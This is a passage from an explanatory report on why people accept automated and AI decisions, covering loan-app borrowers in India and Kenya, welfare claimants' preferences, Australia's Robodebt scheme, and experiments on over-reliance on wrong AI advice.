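Twenty-nine interviews can't show how common gratitude is among Indian borrowers. The researchers recruited only people who had used the apps, through an agency and personal referrals, so they missed anyone who had avoided the apps out of distrust. They also had no comparison group, such as people with similar incomes who had borrowed from a bank. Several participants were delighted to take part because they hoped the report would pass on their thanks to the loan companies. This is striking evidence of gratitude, but hoping the lenders would see their words also gave these participants a reason to be polite.

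Borrowers in Kenya reacted differently. For *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures*, Munyendo, Acar and Aviv interviewed 20 users of loan apps there in July 2021. They too valued getting money within minutes, but they resented what the apps did with their data. Almost all objected to the apps having access to their contacts. One woman had to apologize to her father-in-law after a lender called him about her debt and sent him many messages. More than half of the borrowers also worried about how tempting the easy loans were, and some wanted the government to regulate the apps.

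Half of the Kenyan participants were uncomfortable giving an app all the access it requested but would do so anyway to get a loan. They accepted much the same terms as the Indian borrowers but did not seem to feel that they owed the lender a favour, so needing the money can apparently be enough to make people accept such terms. Gratitude may matter more later, when a borrower decides whether to complain about how a lender treated her.

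The difference may have more to do with who was interviewed and how than with nationality. Of the Kenyan participants, 85% had a degree and 75% were in formal employment, so most were probably less desperate than the Indian borrowers. The interviewer also went through the app's permissions with them one by one, which would make many people uneasy. The Indian interviews focused on people's finances and their ideas of justice in lending, which may have brought out feelings of obligation.

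Other accounts from East Africa show borrowers who felt no duty to a lender that mistreated them. In Mwanaspoti's *Financial freedom*, a man who had repaid half of some loans stopped paying when the lender threatened to call his parents. DW describes a Kenyan who had defaulted on several loans and shrugged off the calls to his family and friends. He took some comfort from the country's 14 million defaulted accounts.

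Borrowers in Asia and Latin America complain about loan apps too. *A Decade of Privacy-Relevant Android App Reviews* found that loan apps accounted for 44% of Indonesian reviews about deleting or stealing data, and it found many similar reviews from India, Mexico and Thailand. So some Indian borrowers do complain, at least when it takes only a minute and they don't have to face the lender.

Gratitude also can't explain all the self-blame in the Indian interviews. The woman who suspected a typing mistake had received no loan, so she had no favour to return. Faith in technology, one of the attitudes that Kapania and colleagues associate with AI authority, fits her case better.

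Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing applicants who scored just above and just below a lender's cut-off. The two groups should be nearly alike, except that only those above it got a loan. Researchers could then ask both groups whether they would challenge the same mistake, such as a wrong date of birth in their file. If those with loans were less willing, gratitude could explain it, but so could fear of losing the next loan. Economists have already used such cut-offs in Kenya and Malawi to measure how digital loans affect people's welfare.

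### Why disclosure does little

Many policies on algorithms rely on disclosure. The organization using an algorithm explains how it works, the people affected notice a problem, and they or their representatives demand a remedy. This requires someone suspicious enough to look for faults and secure enough to act on them.

P3 knew about the penalty and the home visits and agreed to them, but many others clicked "I agree" without reading anything. A clearer notice might have helped those borrowers understand the terms, but they would still have needed the money and felt obliged to accept. A borrower who sees sharing data as proof of honesty may read a notice about data collection as a list of what an honest person should hand over.

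*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* cites a study in Malawi in which telling borrowers about high fees and the risks of default increased demand for digital credit. Perhaps the borrowers had expected worse terms, or perhaps a lender that admitted its fees seemed more honest.

Some people do respond to warnings. After going through the permissions, several of the Kenyan participants said they would avoid loan apps or be more careful with them. But they said so at the end of an interview, and they might act differently when they need money to pay a bill.

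### Four proposals and the evidence for them

Disclosure alone does not change the balance of power between lender and borrower, so Ramesh and colleagues make four further proposals. The first, *critical awareness*, is teaching people to question AI systems and adjust their trust in them. The Kenyan participants' intentions and an episode in India offer slight support for this.

On 23 December 2020 the Reserve Bank of India warned the public about unauthorized loan apps and encouraged people to report them on its complaints portal, Sachet. The portal received 919 complaints about lending apps that month, compared with 133 in the previous three months combined, according to the bank's *Report of the Working Group on Digital Lending* (2021). By March the monthly figure had fallen to 250. The warning may explain only part of the rise, because it came late in December, when the apps were already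 attracting attention from the police and the press. It may also have increased complaints more by telling people where to complain than by making them suspicious.

Ramesh and colleagues also want *collective spaces*, where borrowers can compare experiences anonymously and make demands together. They point to Turkopticon, a site where people doing small online jobs rate those who hire them, but they don't report testing the idea with borrowers. App reviews are a rough equivalent. Complaints in reviews may have contributed to Google's 2023 announcement that it would stop personal loan apps from accessing photos and contacts, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did.

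Their proposal for *community engagement* is that designers work with borrowers to decide which harms to measure. The interviews give a good reason for this, since participants worried more about leaked data and gossip than about discrimination, which gets far more attention from researchers. One woman borrowed through her husband's phone because she suspected the app would offer him more, and she didn't object to the difference. However, a lender that knows what borrowers fear may still not change its app.

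Under the last proposal, *critical reflection*, designers would consider questions such as what happens when predatory lenders reuse freely available AI tools. Ramesh and colleagues call this a first step and offer no evidence that it works. It seems least likely to influence lenders who profit from shaming people, because they already know they use borrowers' contact lists to do it.

### India's lending rules and complaint channels

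Regulation can protect borrowers who would not think to protect themselves. The Reserve Bank of India issued guidelines on digital lending in September 2022 and a new version in May 2025 (Mondaq, *Digital Lending Directions 2025*). In November 2025, the Reserve Bank consolidated its credit rules for non-bank lenders, which run many of the apps or lend through them. It last updated these rules in July 2026 (Reserve Bank of India, 2025).

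Lenders' apps may no longer access a borrower's contacts, call logs, photographs or files. An app may use the camera, microphone or location once to sign up a customer or verify their identity, but only with consent. These rules remove much of the pledge, even if a borrower is willing to offer it. Lenders also can't raise a credit limit automatically, as P3's app seems to have done. The borrower has to request the increase, although a lender might argue that tapping a button to "unlock" a higher limit counts as a request.

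Other protections still depend on the borrower to use them. Lenders must provide a statement of the key facts about a loan and allow at least one day to cancel it. To cancel, the borrower must return the principal and pay a proportionate share of the annual cost, and the lender may keep a reasonable processing fee. Someone who borrowed to pay overdue school fees is unlikely to still have the money the next day. The digital-lending chapter also doesn't require lenders to explain a refusal, so the woman who blamed her typing might still have to guess why she was refused.

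Stricter rules on debt collection take effect on 1 January 2027. *RBI curbs coercive loan recovery practices* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the rules ban threats, anonymous calls and the public humiliation of borrowers or their relatives, friends and co-workers. Collectors may still visit a borrower's home, but the borrower must get at least a day's notice before an agency's first visit.

These rules bind only lenders that the Reserve Bank regulates. In early 2021 its working group found about 1,100 loan apps available to Indian Android users and judged about 600 of them illegal. The bank now publishes a list of the apps that regulated lenders report using, but it doesn't check the entries, so a listing doesn't prove that an app follows the rules.

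A borrower with a complaint must first take it to the lender. If the lender rejects it or doesn't reply within 30 days, she has 90 days to go to the Reserve Bank's ombudsman, according to Bandhan Bank's *Salient Features of the Integrated Ombudsman Scheme, 2026* (2026). A 15-day loan could therefore fall due before the lender's deadline to reply. The service is free, and IANS's *RBI Ombudsman Scheme allows compensation of up to Rs 33 lakh* (2026) reports that the ombudsman can award up to 3 million rupees for financial losses and another 300,000 for expenses, harassment and distress.

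More people are using the scheme. The ombudsman's offices received 367,855 complaints in the year to March 2026, up 24% on the year before, according to IANS's *Complaints against NBFCs jump 43.54 per cent in FY 26* (2026). Complaints about non-bank lenders rose by 44% to 62,962. The figures don't separate loan apps from other lending, and a rise could mean that lenders behaved worse, that they had more customers, or that customers were less patient. They also leave out people who had a grievance but didn't complain.

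Rediff's *RBI Ombudsman* reports that the scheme's central intake office received 911,384 complaints in the year to March 2025 and closed 776,336 of them, about 85%, at the first check because they didn't qualify or weren't really complaints. A borrower who already doubted her right to object could easily take a rejection like this as proof that the mistake was hers.

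## Fear and dependence: complying with decisions one does not trust

People on welfare benefits may go along with decisions they don't trust, like the Kenyan borrowers who resented loan apps but used them. They often have even less choice than the borrowers, because they can't take their claim to a different government. Claimants in the United States and the United Kingdom are warier of AI benefit decisions than non-claimants. In Australia, hundreds of thousands of people repaid debts that the government later admitted had no proper legal basis.

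### Why someone might pay a bill she thinks is wrong

People may obey a decision they doubt because they fear that objecting will bring retaliation or an investigation. They may also obey because they depend on the agency and have nowhere else to turn if it stops helping, or because they are resigned and think objecting will achieve nothing.

These reasons often occur together, and a little arithmetic shows how they combine. Suppose an agency demands $1,600 from a claimant who is sure she doesn't owe it. If she weighs it up coolly, she objects only when

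*qD* > *c* + *pL*

*D* is the sum in dispute, and *q* is the chance she thinks she has of winning. *c* is the time and trouble of objecting, *p* is the chance she sees of retaliation, and *L* is what she would lose if it happened.

Suppose she puts her chance of winning at 30%, which gives objecting an expected gain of $480. She counts the effort of making phone calls and finding old payslips as a $300 cost. She also sees a 5% chance of losing benefits worth $6,000, which adds another $300. She pays because the expected gain is less than the $600 total cost. She would object if she had no fear of retaliation, had other income and stood to lose only $2,000, or thought her chance of winning was 50%.

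Few people do such sums, but the example shows why someone may not challenge a decision even when she is certain it is wrong. She may be sure that she owes nothing but doubt that she can prove it.

### What welfare claimants would accept

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, asked 3,249 people about AI that decides benefit claims faster than public servants do but wrongly refuses more people. They ran three studies:

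| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 | 800 |
| Share claiming benefits | 20% | 48% | 50% |
| Choice | AI or public servant | AI or public servant | One of two AI programs |
| Usual wait | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| Time the AI saves | 1–6 weeks | 0–3 weeks | 0–50% |
| Extra wrongful refusals | 5–30% | 0–20% | 0–50% |
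| Extra refusals that cancel out the time saved | 2.4 points per week | 5 points per week | 0.2 points per 1% of the wait |

In the first two studies, participants rated each combination of speed and accuracy from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In the third, they chose one AI program from each of 30 pairs. About half the participants in each study gave their own views. Among the rest, claimants answered as they thought non-claimants would, and vice versa.

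The last row of the table compares how much speed helped the AI with how much errors hurt it. In the first study, saving a week raised the AI's score about as much as 2.4 percentage points of extra wrongful refusals lowered it. The three studies' rates agree closely when the time saved is measured as a share of the usual wait. A week is an eighth of the usual wait in the first study and a quarter in the second, and in every study a 1% shorter wait made up for about 0.2 percentage points of extra wrongful refusals.

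These rates don't mean that people wanted the AI. British participants leaned towards a public servant even when the AI was equally fast and accurate, giving it an average of 45.4, below the midpoint. An AI that was a week faster but wrongly refused people 5 percentage points more often would presumably score about the same. The wording may also have confused some participants in the third study, who read that public servants wrongly refuse 30% of the time. A 10% higher chance could then mean either 33% or 40%.

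On average, claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide at every combination of speed and accuracy in the first two studies. The gap averaged 5.9 points in the United States and 5.7 in the United Kingdom, which is small compared with the differences between individuals. British scores for the equally good AI had a standard deviation of 28.7, about five times the gap, so many claimants must have been more willing than the typical non-claimant to let the AI decide.

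The third study didn't include a human alternative, but it gives a clue to what claimants care about. Halving the wait made non-claimants 19 percentage points more likely to choose a program, but claimants only 11 points more likely. Overall, claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, while their concern about errors was only 9% weaker. This is surprising, because one might expect people short of money to want a quick answer most. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants have other priorities that outsiders don't recognize, though the study can't show what those are.

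### Why the average misleads

A government that consulted the public about such a system would mostly hear from people who don't claim benefits. If *s* is the share of claimants and *g* is the gap between the two groups' averages, the public's average is *sg* below the non-claimants' and (1 − *s*)*g* above the claimants'. With the American figures of 20% and 5.9 points, it is 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average and 4.7 above the claimants'. If non-claimants gave an AI 52 out of 100, the public average would be 50.8, and the government could truthfully report that people narrowly favoured the AI. Claimants would average 46.1, which favours a public servant.

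Non-claimants may not be able to correct for this by imagining themselves on benefits. In the first study, they overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points on average, about the size of the real gap, and seem to have assumed that claimants felt much as they did. Claimants also misjudged non-claimants in that study, guessing 4.8 points too low.

In the British study, the researchers paid participants 3 pence for each of their 20 guesses that fell within 5 points of the other group's average, up to 60 pence on top of a £1.60 fee. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses were off by 0.9 points, which could be chance. Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits before, knew claimants or expected to claim soon.

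In the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), Dong calls it a "dangerous assumption" that average opinion reflects everyone's situation. That assumption could affect trust in the government as well as benefits policy. In both groups of British participants, the combinations that made people least willing to use the AI would also most reduce their trust in a government that adopted it.

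The researchers told some of the British participants that claimants could appeal to a public servant. These participants believed this, but it made no clear difference to whether they wanted the AI. Perhaps they thought that an appeal would come too late to pay the rent, or that a claimant would struggle to win one.

The claimants' wariness fits other evidence on income. In the 47-country survey, people with low incomes trusted AI least, and the OECD found financially insecure people less hopeful about their government's use of it. But distrusting AI doesn't let them avoid it. A claimant who would rather deal with an official still has to apply if the agency switches to AI, and the agency will record only that it processed her claim.

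### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme sent benefit recipients automated demands for money between 2015 and 2019. It was simple automation rather than AI in the usual sense, since the software compared two sets of records and did some division. But the recipients faced much the same problem as someone wrongly accused by an AI system. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview.

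Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, knew what people had declared for each fortnight. The tax office knew what employers had paid them, often as a single figure for the year. Staff had long compared the two, treating a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Each year they took the roughly 20,000 cases that looked most like overpayments, checked the files, contacted the people concerned and, if necessary, asked employers for details.

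Robodebt replaced most of this work with letters asking people to go online and explain the mismatches. The original plan covered 866,857 mismatches from three past financial years. If someone didn't reply, or just confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given. It then calculated how much benefit the person should have received at this average income, treated anything paid above that amount as a debt, and could add a 10% penalty.

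Suppose, with invented numbers and a simplified benefit rule, that Kate earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other 13 fortnights she has no income and receives a benefit of $500, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above $100. She declares everything correctly and owes nothing. The software spreads her $26,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 for each. At that income her benefit would be

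500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50,

so it finds that she received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights. Her debt is $5,850, or $6,435 with the penalty.

Averaging gave the right result for someone with the same pay every fortnight, so the errors fell on people with irregular work, who were also likely to move on and off benefits. In-house lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. O'Brien and Chen (2024), in *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, report that pilot testing found errors in 95% of cases, most of which made the debt too large. The department went ahead anyway, and by late January 2017 it had used averaging to claim debts from 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

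### Why people paid what they did not owe

Recipients had to prove the software wrong, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed and others wouldn't help. Officials had left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. The royal commission concluded that some people "undoubtedly" paid money they didn't owe because they were in no position, practically or psychologically, to show otherwise.

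A Senate committee had heard similar evidence in 2017. The first chapter of its report, Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, describes people who paid debts they didn't believe they owed because challenging them was too difficult or stressful. Others paid because they assumed the government wouldn't make a mistake. The department received payment from both groups, but only the second trusted the decision.

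Resignation was apparently common. Parliament of Australia's *Debt recovery* describes a man in Whyalla, South Australia, who got a letter claiming he owed $1,600. He couldn't understand how he could owe that much but felt resigned to paying it. The charity that helped him told the committee that many of its clients felt the same and often didn't know how to get Centrelink to explain its figures.

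The man's chances may have been better than he thought. The committee found that debts often shrank sharply once someone reached a specialist or obtained a review. One man's debt fell from $3,000 to $50, and a pensioner's fell from $7,000 to nothing. However, the people who sought help or a review may have had the clearest cases or the best records, so their success doesn't show what would have happened if everyone who paid had done the same.

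Dependence on benefits made it hard to refuse to repay. About 40% of the people with these debts still received benefits, and the department could take money out of their payments, usually 15%, without going to court. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the deductions started automatically if someone hadn't agreed to a repayment plan within 28 days of the debt notice. A recipient who did nothing could therefore still appear to be repaying. One woman on a low income agreed to repay a $250 debt at a rate she couldn't afford, just to have an arrangement in place.

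People who had left the benefit system had more to fear from debt collectors. The department gave private firms 42% of the debts from July 2016 to February 2017. It had sent some letters to the wrong addresses, so about 5,000 people first heard of their debt when a collector contacted them. The firms earned commission on what they recovered, and O'Brien and Chen report that some made repeated threatening calls and falsely claimed they could seize assets or wages.

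Some threats were empty but hard for an ordinary person to check. The New Daily (2023) describes a debt collector's letters warning that people who didn't repay could face legal action or a ban on leaving the country. Such bans normally applied only to people who owed child support, and government procedure reserved lawsuits for debts above $10,000 that the person could afford to repay. In the arithmetic above, the letters raised people's estimates of *p* and *L* without changing the real risk. Other recipients feared damage to their credit rating, or falling behind on the mortgage and losing their home.

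The way the government talked about welfare also caused fear. It launched Robodebt alongside a measure assigning federal police officers to welfare fraud. The commission noted that people often mentioned the two "in the same breath", and thought this was no coincidence. An honest person who had made a small mistake years ago might well have wondered whether objecting would lead to closer scrutiny.

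People often needed payslips from a former employer to disprove a debt, and some were ashamed to ask because they would have to reveal that they had been on benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals", and some people died by suicide after receiving demands. RNZ (2023) reports that many recipients borrowed money, sold their cars or spent their savings to pay debts they believed were due within weeks. The commission recommended that the benefits agency avoid language and conduct that add to the stigma of receiving help.

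The department then treated compliance as agreement. Crikey (2017) reports that it encouraged people to start repaying a debt even while they disputed it, but took starting a payment plan as a concession that the debt was correct. It would therefore have treated someone who paid $5 a week to keep the collectors away as accepting the software's calculation.

No one can say how many people paid for each reason. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people, but some of them may have owed something, and others had the money taken from their benefits or tax refunds without deciding to pay. The evidence about motives comes mostly from people who contacted an inquiry, a charity or a legal centre, so it may miss those who were too frightened or ashamed to tell anyone.

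### How Robodebt ended

Public anger alone didn't stop the scheme. By January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of reports of wrong debts, but the government attacked its critics and said it was recovering taxpayers' money. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded that the system produced accurate debts from the information available. Ministers used his report to defend the scheme. The commission later found that officials had misled his office about the legal advice.

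Some recipients won at a tribunal, where members ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so people who received demands had little way of learning that others had successfully challenged theirs.

Two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In one, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. The government sought advice from its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, who said in September that average income couldn't establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled the other case, accepting a court declaration to the same effect, and announced on 19 November that it would stop claiming debts on the tax office's figures alone.

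Recipients started a class action the same day. The government announced refunds in May 2020 and settled the action that November, but the royal commission's findings later gave lawyers grounds to seek more. In June 2026 a judge approved another $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, an average of $3,800 each, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The scheme, originally budgeted to save $1.7 billion, has cost the government more than $2.4 billion.

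### Gaining something or losing it

The Indian borrowers and the Australians who paid incorrect debts both went along with automated systems that treated them badly. The borrowers were mostly grateful, while many of the Australians were frightened or worn down. This may be because the apps offered loans that the borrowers couldn't get elsewhere, while Robodebt threatened money people already had. If so, poverty makes people comply whether they feel grateful or afraid.

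The welfare claimants' answers are compatible with this hypothesis. The AI in that research offered them a benefit that a public servant could also have granted, so they had no special reason to be grateful for it, and its extra mistakes could cost them income they were entitled to. Their lack of interest in speed might have a similar cause, since they were already receiving benefits and quicker decisions on new claims would have done little for them. However, the researchers had asked them to imagine applying.

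The loan studies also contain evidence against this explanation. The Kenyan borrowers got the same kind of quick money as the Indian borrowers but resented the apps, so a scarce benefit doesn't always produce gratitude. Many Indian borrowers excused the apps despite knowing about the harassment, so people can remain grateful even under threat. Robodebt also differed from the loans in ways unrelated to gains and losses. It implied that people had cheated, and it came from a government, whereas borrowers had chosen to approach the loan companies.

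An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could ask benefit recipients to imagine the same software, with the same error rate, in one of three roles:

- awarding an emergency grant that nobody else offers
- awarding a grant that an official could also approve
- reviewing a payment of the same size that the person already receives

None of the descriptions would suggest cheating. Everyone would then read that the software had made a $200 mistake at their expense, and say whether they would object and how grateful, afraid and trusting they felt. The hypothesis predicts the most gratitude for the emergency grant and the most fear for the review, with many people in both groups not objecting. If neither gratitude nor fear differed much across the three roles, the hypothesis would be wrong.

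An imaginary review is less frightening than a real one, so researchers should also follow real borrowers. They could interview the same people when a loan arrives, shortly before it falls due and after a missed payment. The app first provides money, but by the end it threatens the borrower's savings and reputation. Borrowers' gratitude should therefore turn to fear, even among those who never complain. The same could happen to a courier whose app first provides work and later threatens to close the account. If borrowers stayed grateful after the threats began, a sense of obligation would explain their silence better than fear.

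## Whether people who accept AI also follow it when it is wrong

A stallholder who tells her sister that the machine must be right is giving an opinion, which doesn't show how she will act. If her lender's app later recommends borrowing more than she can repay, she may follow the advice or do her own sums first.

In experiments where an AI gives wrong advice, people often follow it, and those who trust AI more seem to follow it more often. It is much less clear whether distrusting officials, respecting authority or being short of money also makes people more likely to follow wrong advice.

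### Trusting AI and following its mistakes

In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used puzzles whose tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people at a university laboratory each tried seven puzzles, and 238 of them could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, and it explained both with equal confidence.

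Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% is the simple measure of over-reliance, but it overstates the chatbot's influence because many people get these puzzles wrong unaided. The 121 participants without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to one solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points on average, including puzzles on which people didn't ask for any. If it affected only the puzzles on which they asked, it lowered accuracy on those by about 27 points.

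People who trusted AI more also followed more of its wrong answers. Each extra standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of following a wrong answer by about 3.5, which would raise the average rate of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to about 93% (14 to 1).

This is fairly direct evidence that trust in AI is associated with over-reliance on it. However, Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so some participants may have reported trusting AI because they had just spent several minutes taking its advice. In this experiment, people who did better on a two-minute intelligence test followed far fewer wrong answers, perhaps because they were better at spotting them. In the second experiment, trust again predicted how often people followed the chatbot, but test scores did not.

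### Doctors who received flawed advice

Doctors know more about medicine than most people know about logic puzzles, and they have stronger reasons to check an AI's answers. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

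Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
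| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the doctors given flawed advice still got about 62% of first-choice diagnoses right on the other three, though some of them never looked at the bad advice.

The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT. On three cases, doctors in the second group received wrong advice while the first group received correct advice, so the results can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the benefit of correct advice. The trial also had no group without AI training, so the training may have helped even though it didn't prevent the errors.

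A study of radiologists found a much larger effect. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. Among very experienced radiologists it fell less, from 82% to 46%.

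### Community health workers in India

Community health workers often have nobody nearby to ask for a second opinion. India has nearly a million Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs, who support mothers and newborns in rural areas. They are typically women from the communities they serve, with a high-school education.

In an early study in rural India, Okolo and colleagues found that community health workers credited AI with more expertise than their own. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) notes that these workers often thought AI outputs were infallible, and that in later research ASHAs (community health workers in India) widely misread even simple visual explanations of an AI's diagnoses. The early study predates today's chatbots. It also examined only what the workers thought of AI, so it can't show how often they would have acted on a wrong output.

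Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, came closer to testing that. They gave 61 ASHAs in rural Rajasthan both correct and incorrect advice from four versions of a WhatsApp chatbot. The medical content was identical, but the voice differed:

- one version told stories about other ASHAs
- one described what most ASHAs do
- one spoke formally for the health department
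- one was neutral

The ASHAs liked the storytelling version best, and they often trusted it even when it was wrong. They liked the health department's voice least, but it made them pause, cross-check and resist advice that seemed inconsistent. Both effects were stronger when official guidance clashed with local conditions.

The official voice reduced over-reliance, although one would expect it to produce the most if respect for hierarchy made people overtrust AI. Perhaps ASHAs know the department's rules well enough to notice when an official-sounding message breaks them, or have learned from experience that official instructions don't always work in a real household. The study didn't group the ASHAs by how much they respected authority, so deference could still be linked to over-reliance.

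The results also suggest that a developer who tested the four versions and kept the one users preferred would have chosen the one whose mistakes they were most likely to accept.

### Real patients in Nigeria

The ASHAs were responding to scenarios, but *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied visits by real patients to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Twenty-one community health workers saw patients on 660 visits between January and May 2025. After each consultation, the worker wrote a care plan, received feedback on it from a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, and could then revise the plan. A physician examined the same patient separately and provided the actual treatment, so bad advice couldn't harm anyone.

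The researchers had trained the workers to treat the feedback as possibly flawed and adopt only what they agreed with. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the workers followed about a third of them.

The AI's recommendations on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it, and the workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. They accepted a much smaller share of outputs than Ben in the invented example, but were hardly any better than he was at telling which to accept. If half of all the recommendations were unhelpful, the workers adopted roughly six unhelpful ones for every ten patients.

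The workers overwhelmingly said the feedback was helpful, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. University physicians who later read the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

Their judgement isn't a perfect standard, but laboratory results didn't show much benefit either. After the feedback, workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more anaemia and urinary tract infection tests that would have. They didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. A clinic that judged the AI by staff satisfaction or a review of staff paperwork would have concluded that it was working well.

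### When people can't tell good answers from bad

People may follow wrong advice simply because they can't recognize it, whatever they think of AI. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that people had put to doctors on a health website and had GPT-3, a model that is now very old, answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI's answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people without medical expertise then rated a selection of answers without knowing who had written them:

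| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Participants rated the inaccurate AI answers at least as highly as the doctors' answers, though the differences could be due to chance. Trust in AI can't explain these ratings, because participants didn't know which answers came from AI. In a separate experiment, participants identified the source correctly only about half the time.

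Another 100 people read that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. Attributing the inaccurate answers to a doctor made no clear difference to how trustworthy people found them. So some apparent overtrust in AI may come from the difficulty of judging medical advice from anyone. However, participants were only imagining themselves as patients.

Someone who can't judge an answer may go by how confident it sounds, and how confident it sounds depends partly on the language. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 English-French, 45 English-German and 45 English-Japanese bilinguals. Participants saw hard geography questions with the first few words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the answer up.

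| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on answers that sounded certain | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| Certain-sounding answers that were wrong (GPT-4o) | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Estimated risk of relying on a wrong one | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The last row is the product of the two above it. It is highest in Japanese, mostly because people relied more on answers that sounded certain. They also relied more on hesitant answers in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge a lot in ordinary conversation, so they may not read "I think" as a warning.

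Because each person answered in both languages, differences between people can't explain why they relied on AI more in Japanese. The result is also unexpected given that Japan was near the bottom of the 47-country survey on trust in AI. But bilingual people recruited online may have little in common with the average person in Japan.

Rathi and colleagues didn't show anyone a complete answer, so they didn't observe people following wrong ones. Their estimate assumes that people rely on answers that sound certain equally often whether they are right or wrong. The puzzle-solvers followed right answers somewhat more often than wrong ones, so the true risk may be a little lower. The error rates come from a separate set of exam questions and a model from 2024, and newer models would have different rates.

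### Whether experience corrects misplaced trust

In their third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave tested whether people learn from experience when to trust AI. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of its right answers (92% against 88%), so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

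Participants still followed 58% of the AI's wrong answers, even though they had money at stake and learned of every mistake. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

Few people get such feedback in ordinary life. If software refuses a borrower a loan, she never learns whether she would have repaid it. Experience can also create misplaced trust. In the mammogram study, the system's first 10 suggestions were all correct so that it would seem credible, and the errors came later. A health worker whose chatbot has been right about ten fevers may have good reason to trust it on an eleventh, but less reason to trust it on a complicated pregnancy.

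Experiencing AI decisions may also not change people's views. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes a field experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv with more than 1,500 American workers on an online labour platform. In the first of three survey waves, in February 2023, the workers said whether they supported using algorithms instead of officials for decisions such as granting parole and allocating food stamps.

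Three days later, the workers learned whether they had got a $3 task, which most would prefer, or a $1 task. Some read that an algorithm had decided, and others read that a staff member had. The assignment was actually random in both cases, and the two tasks were the same work under different names. Four to seven days after that, an apparently different employer asked the workers again for their views on algorithms.

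Workers assigned to a task by the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort than those who thought a person had assigned them. But their support for AI in public policy didn't change, even if the algorithm had denied them the better-paid task. Of these workers, 73% correctly remembered that the algorithm had made the decision, so their support didn't stay the same simply because they had missed who decided.

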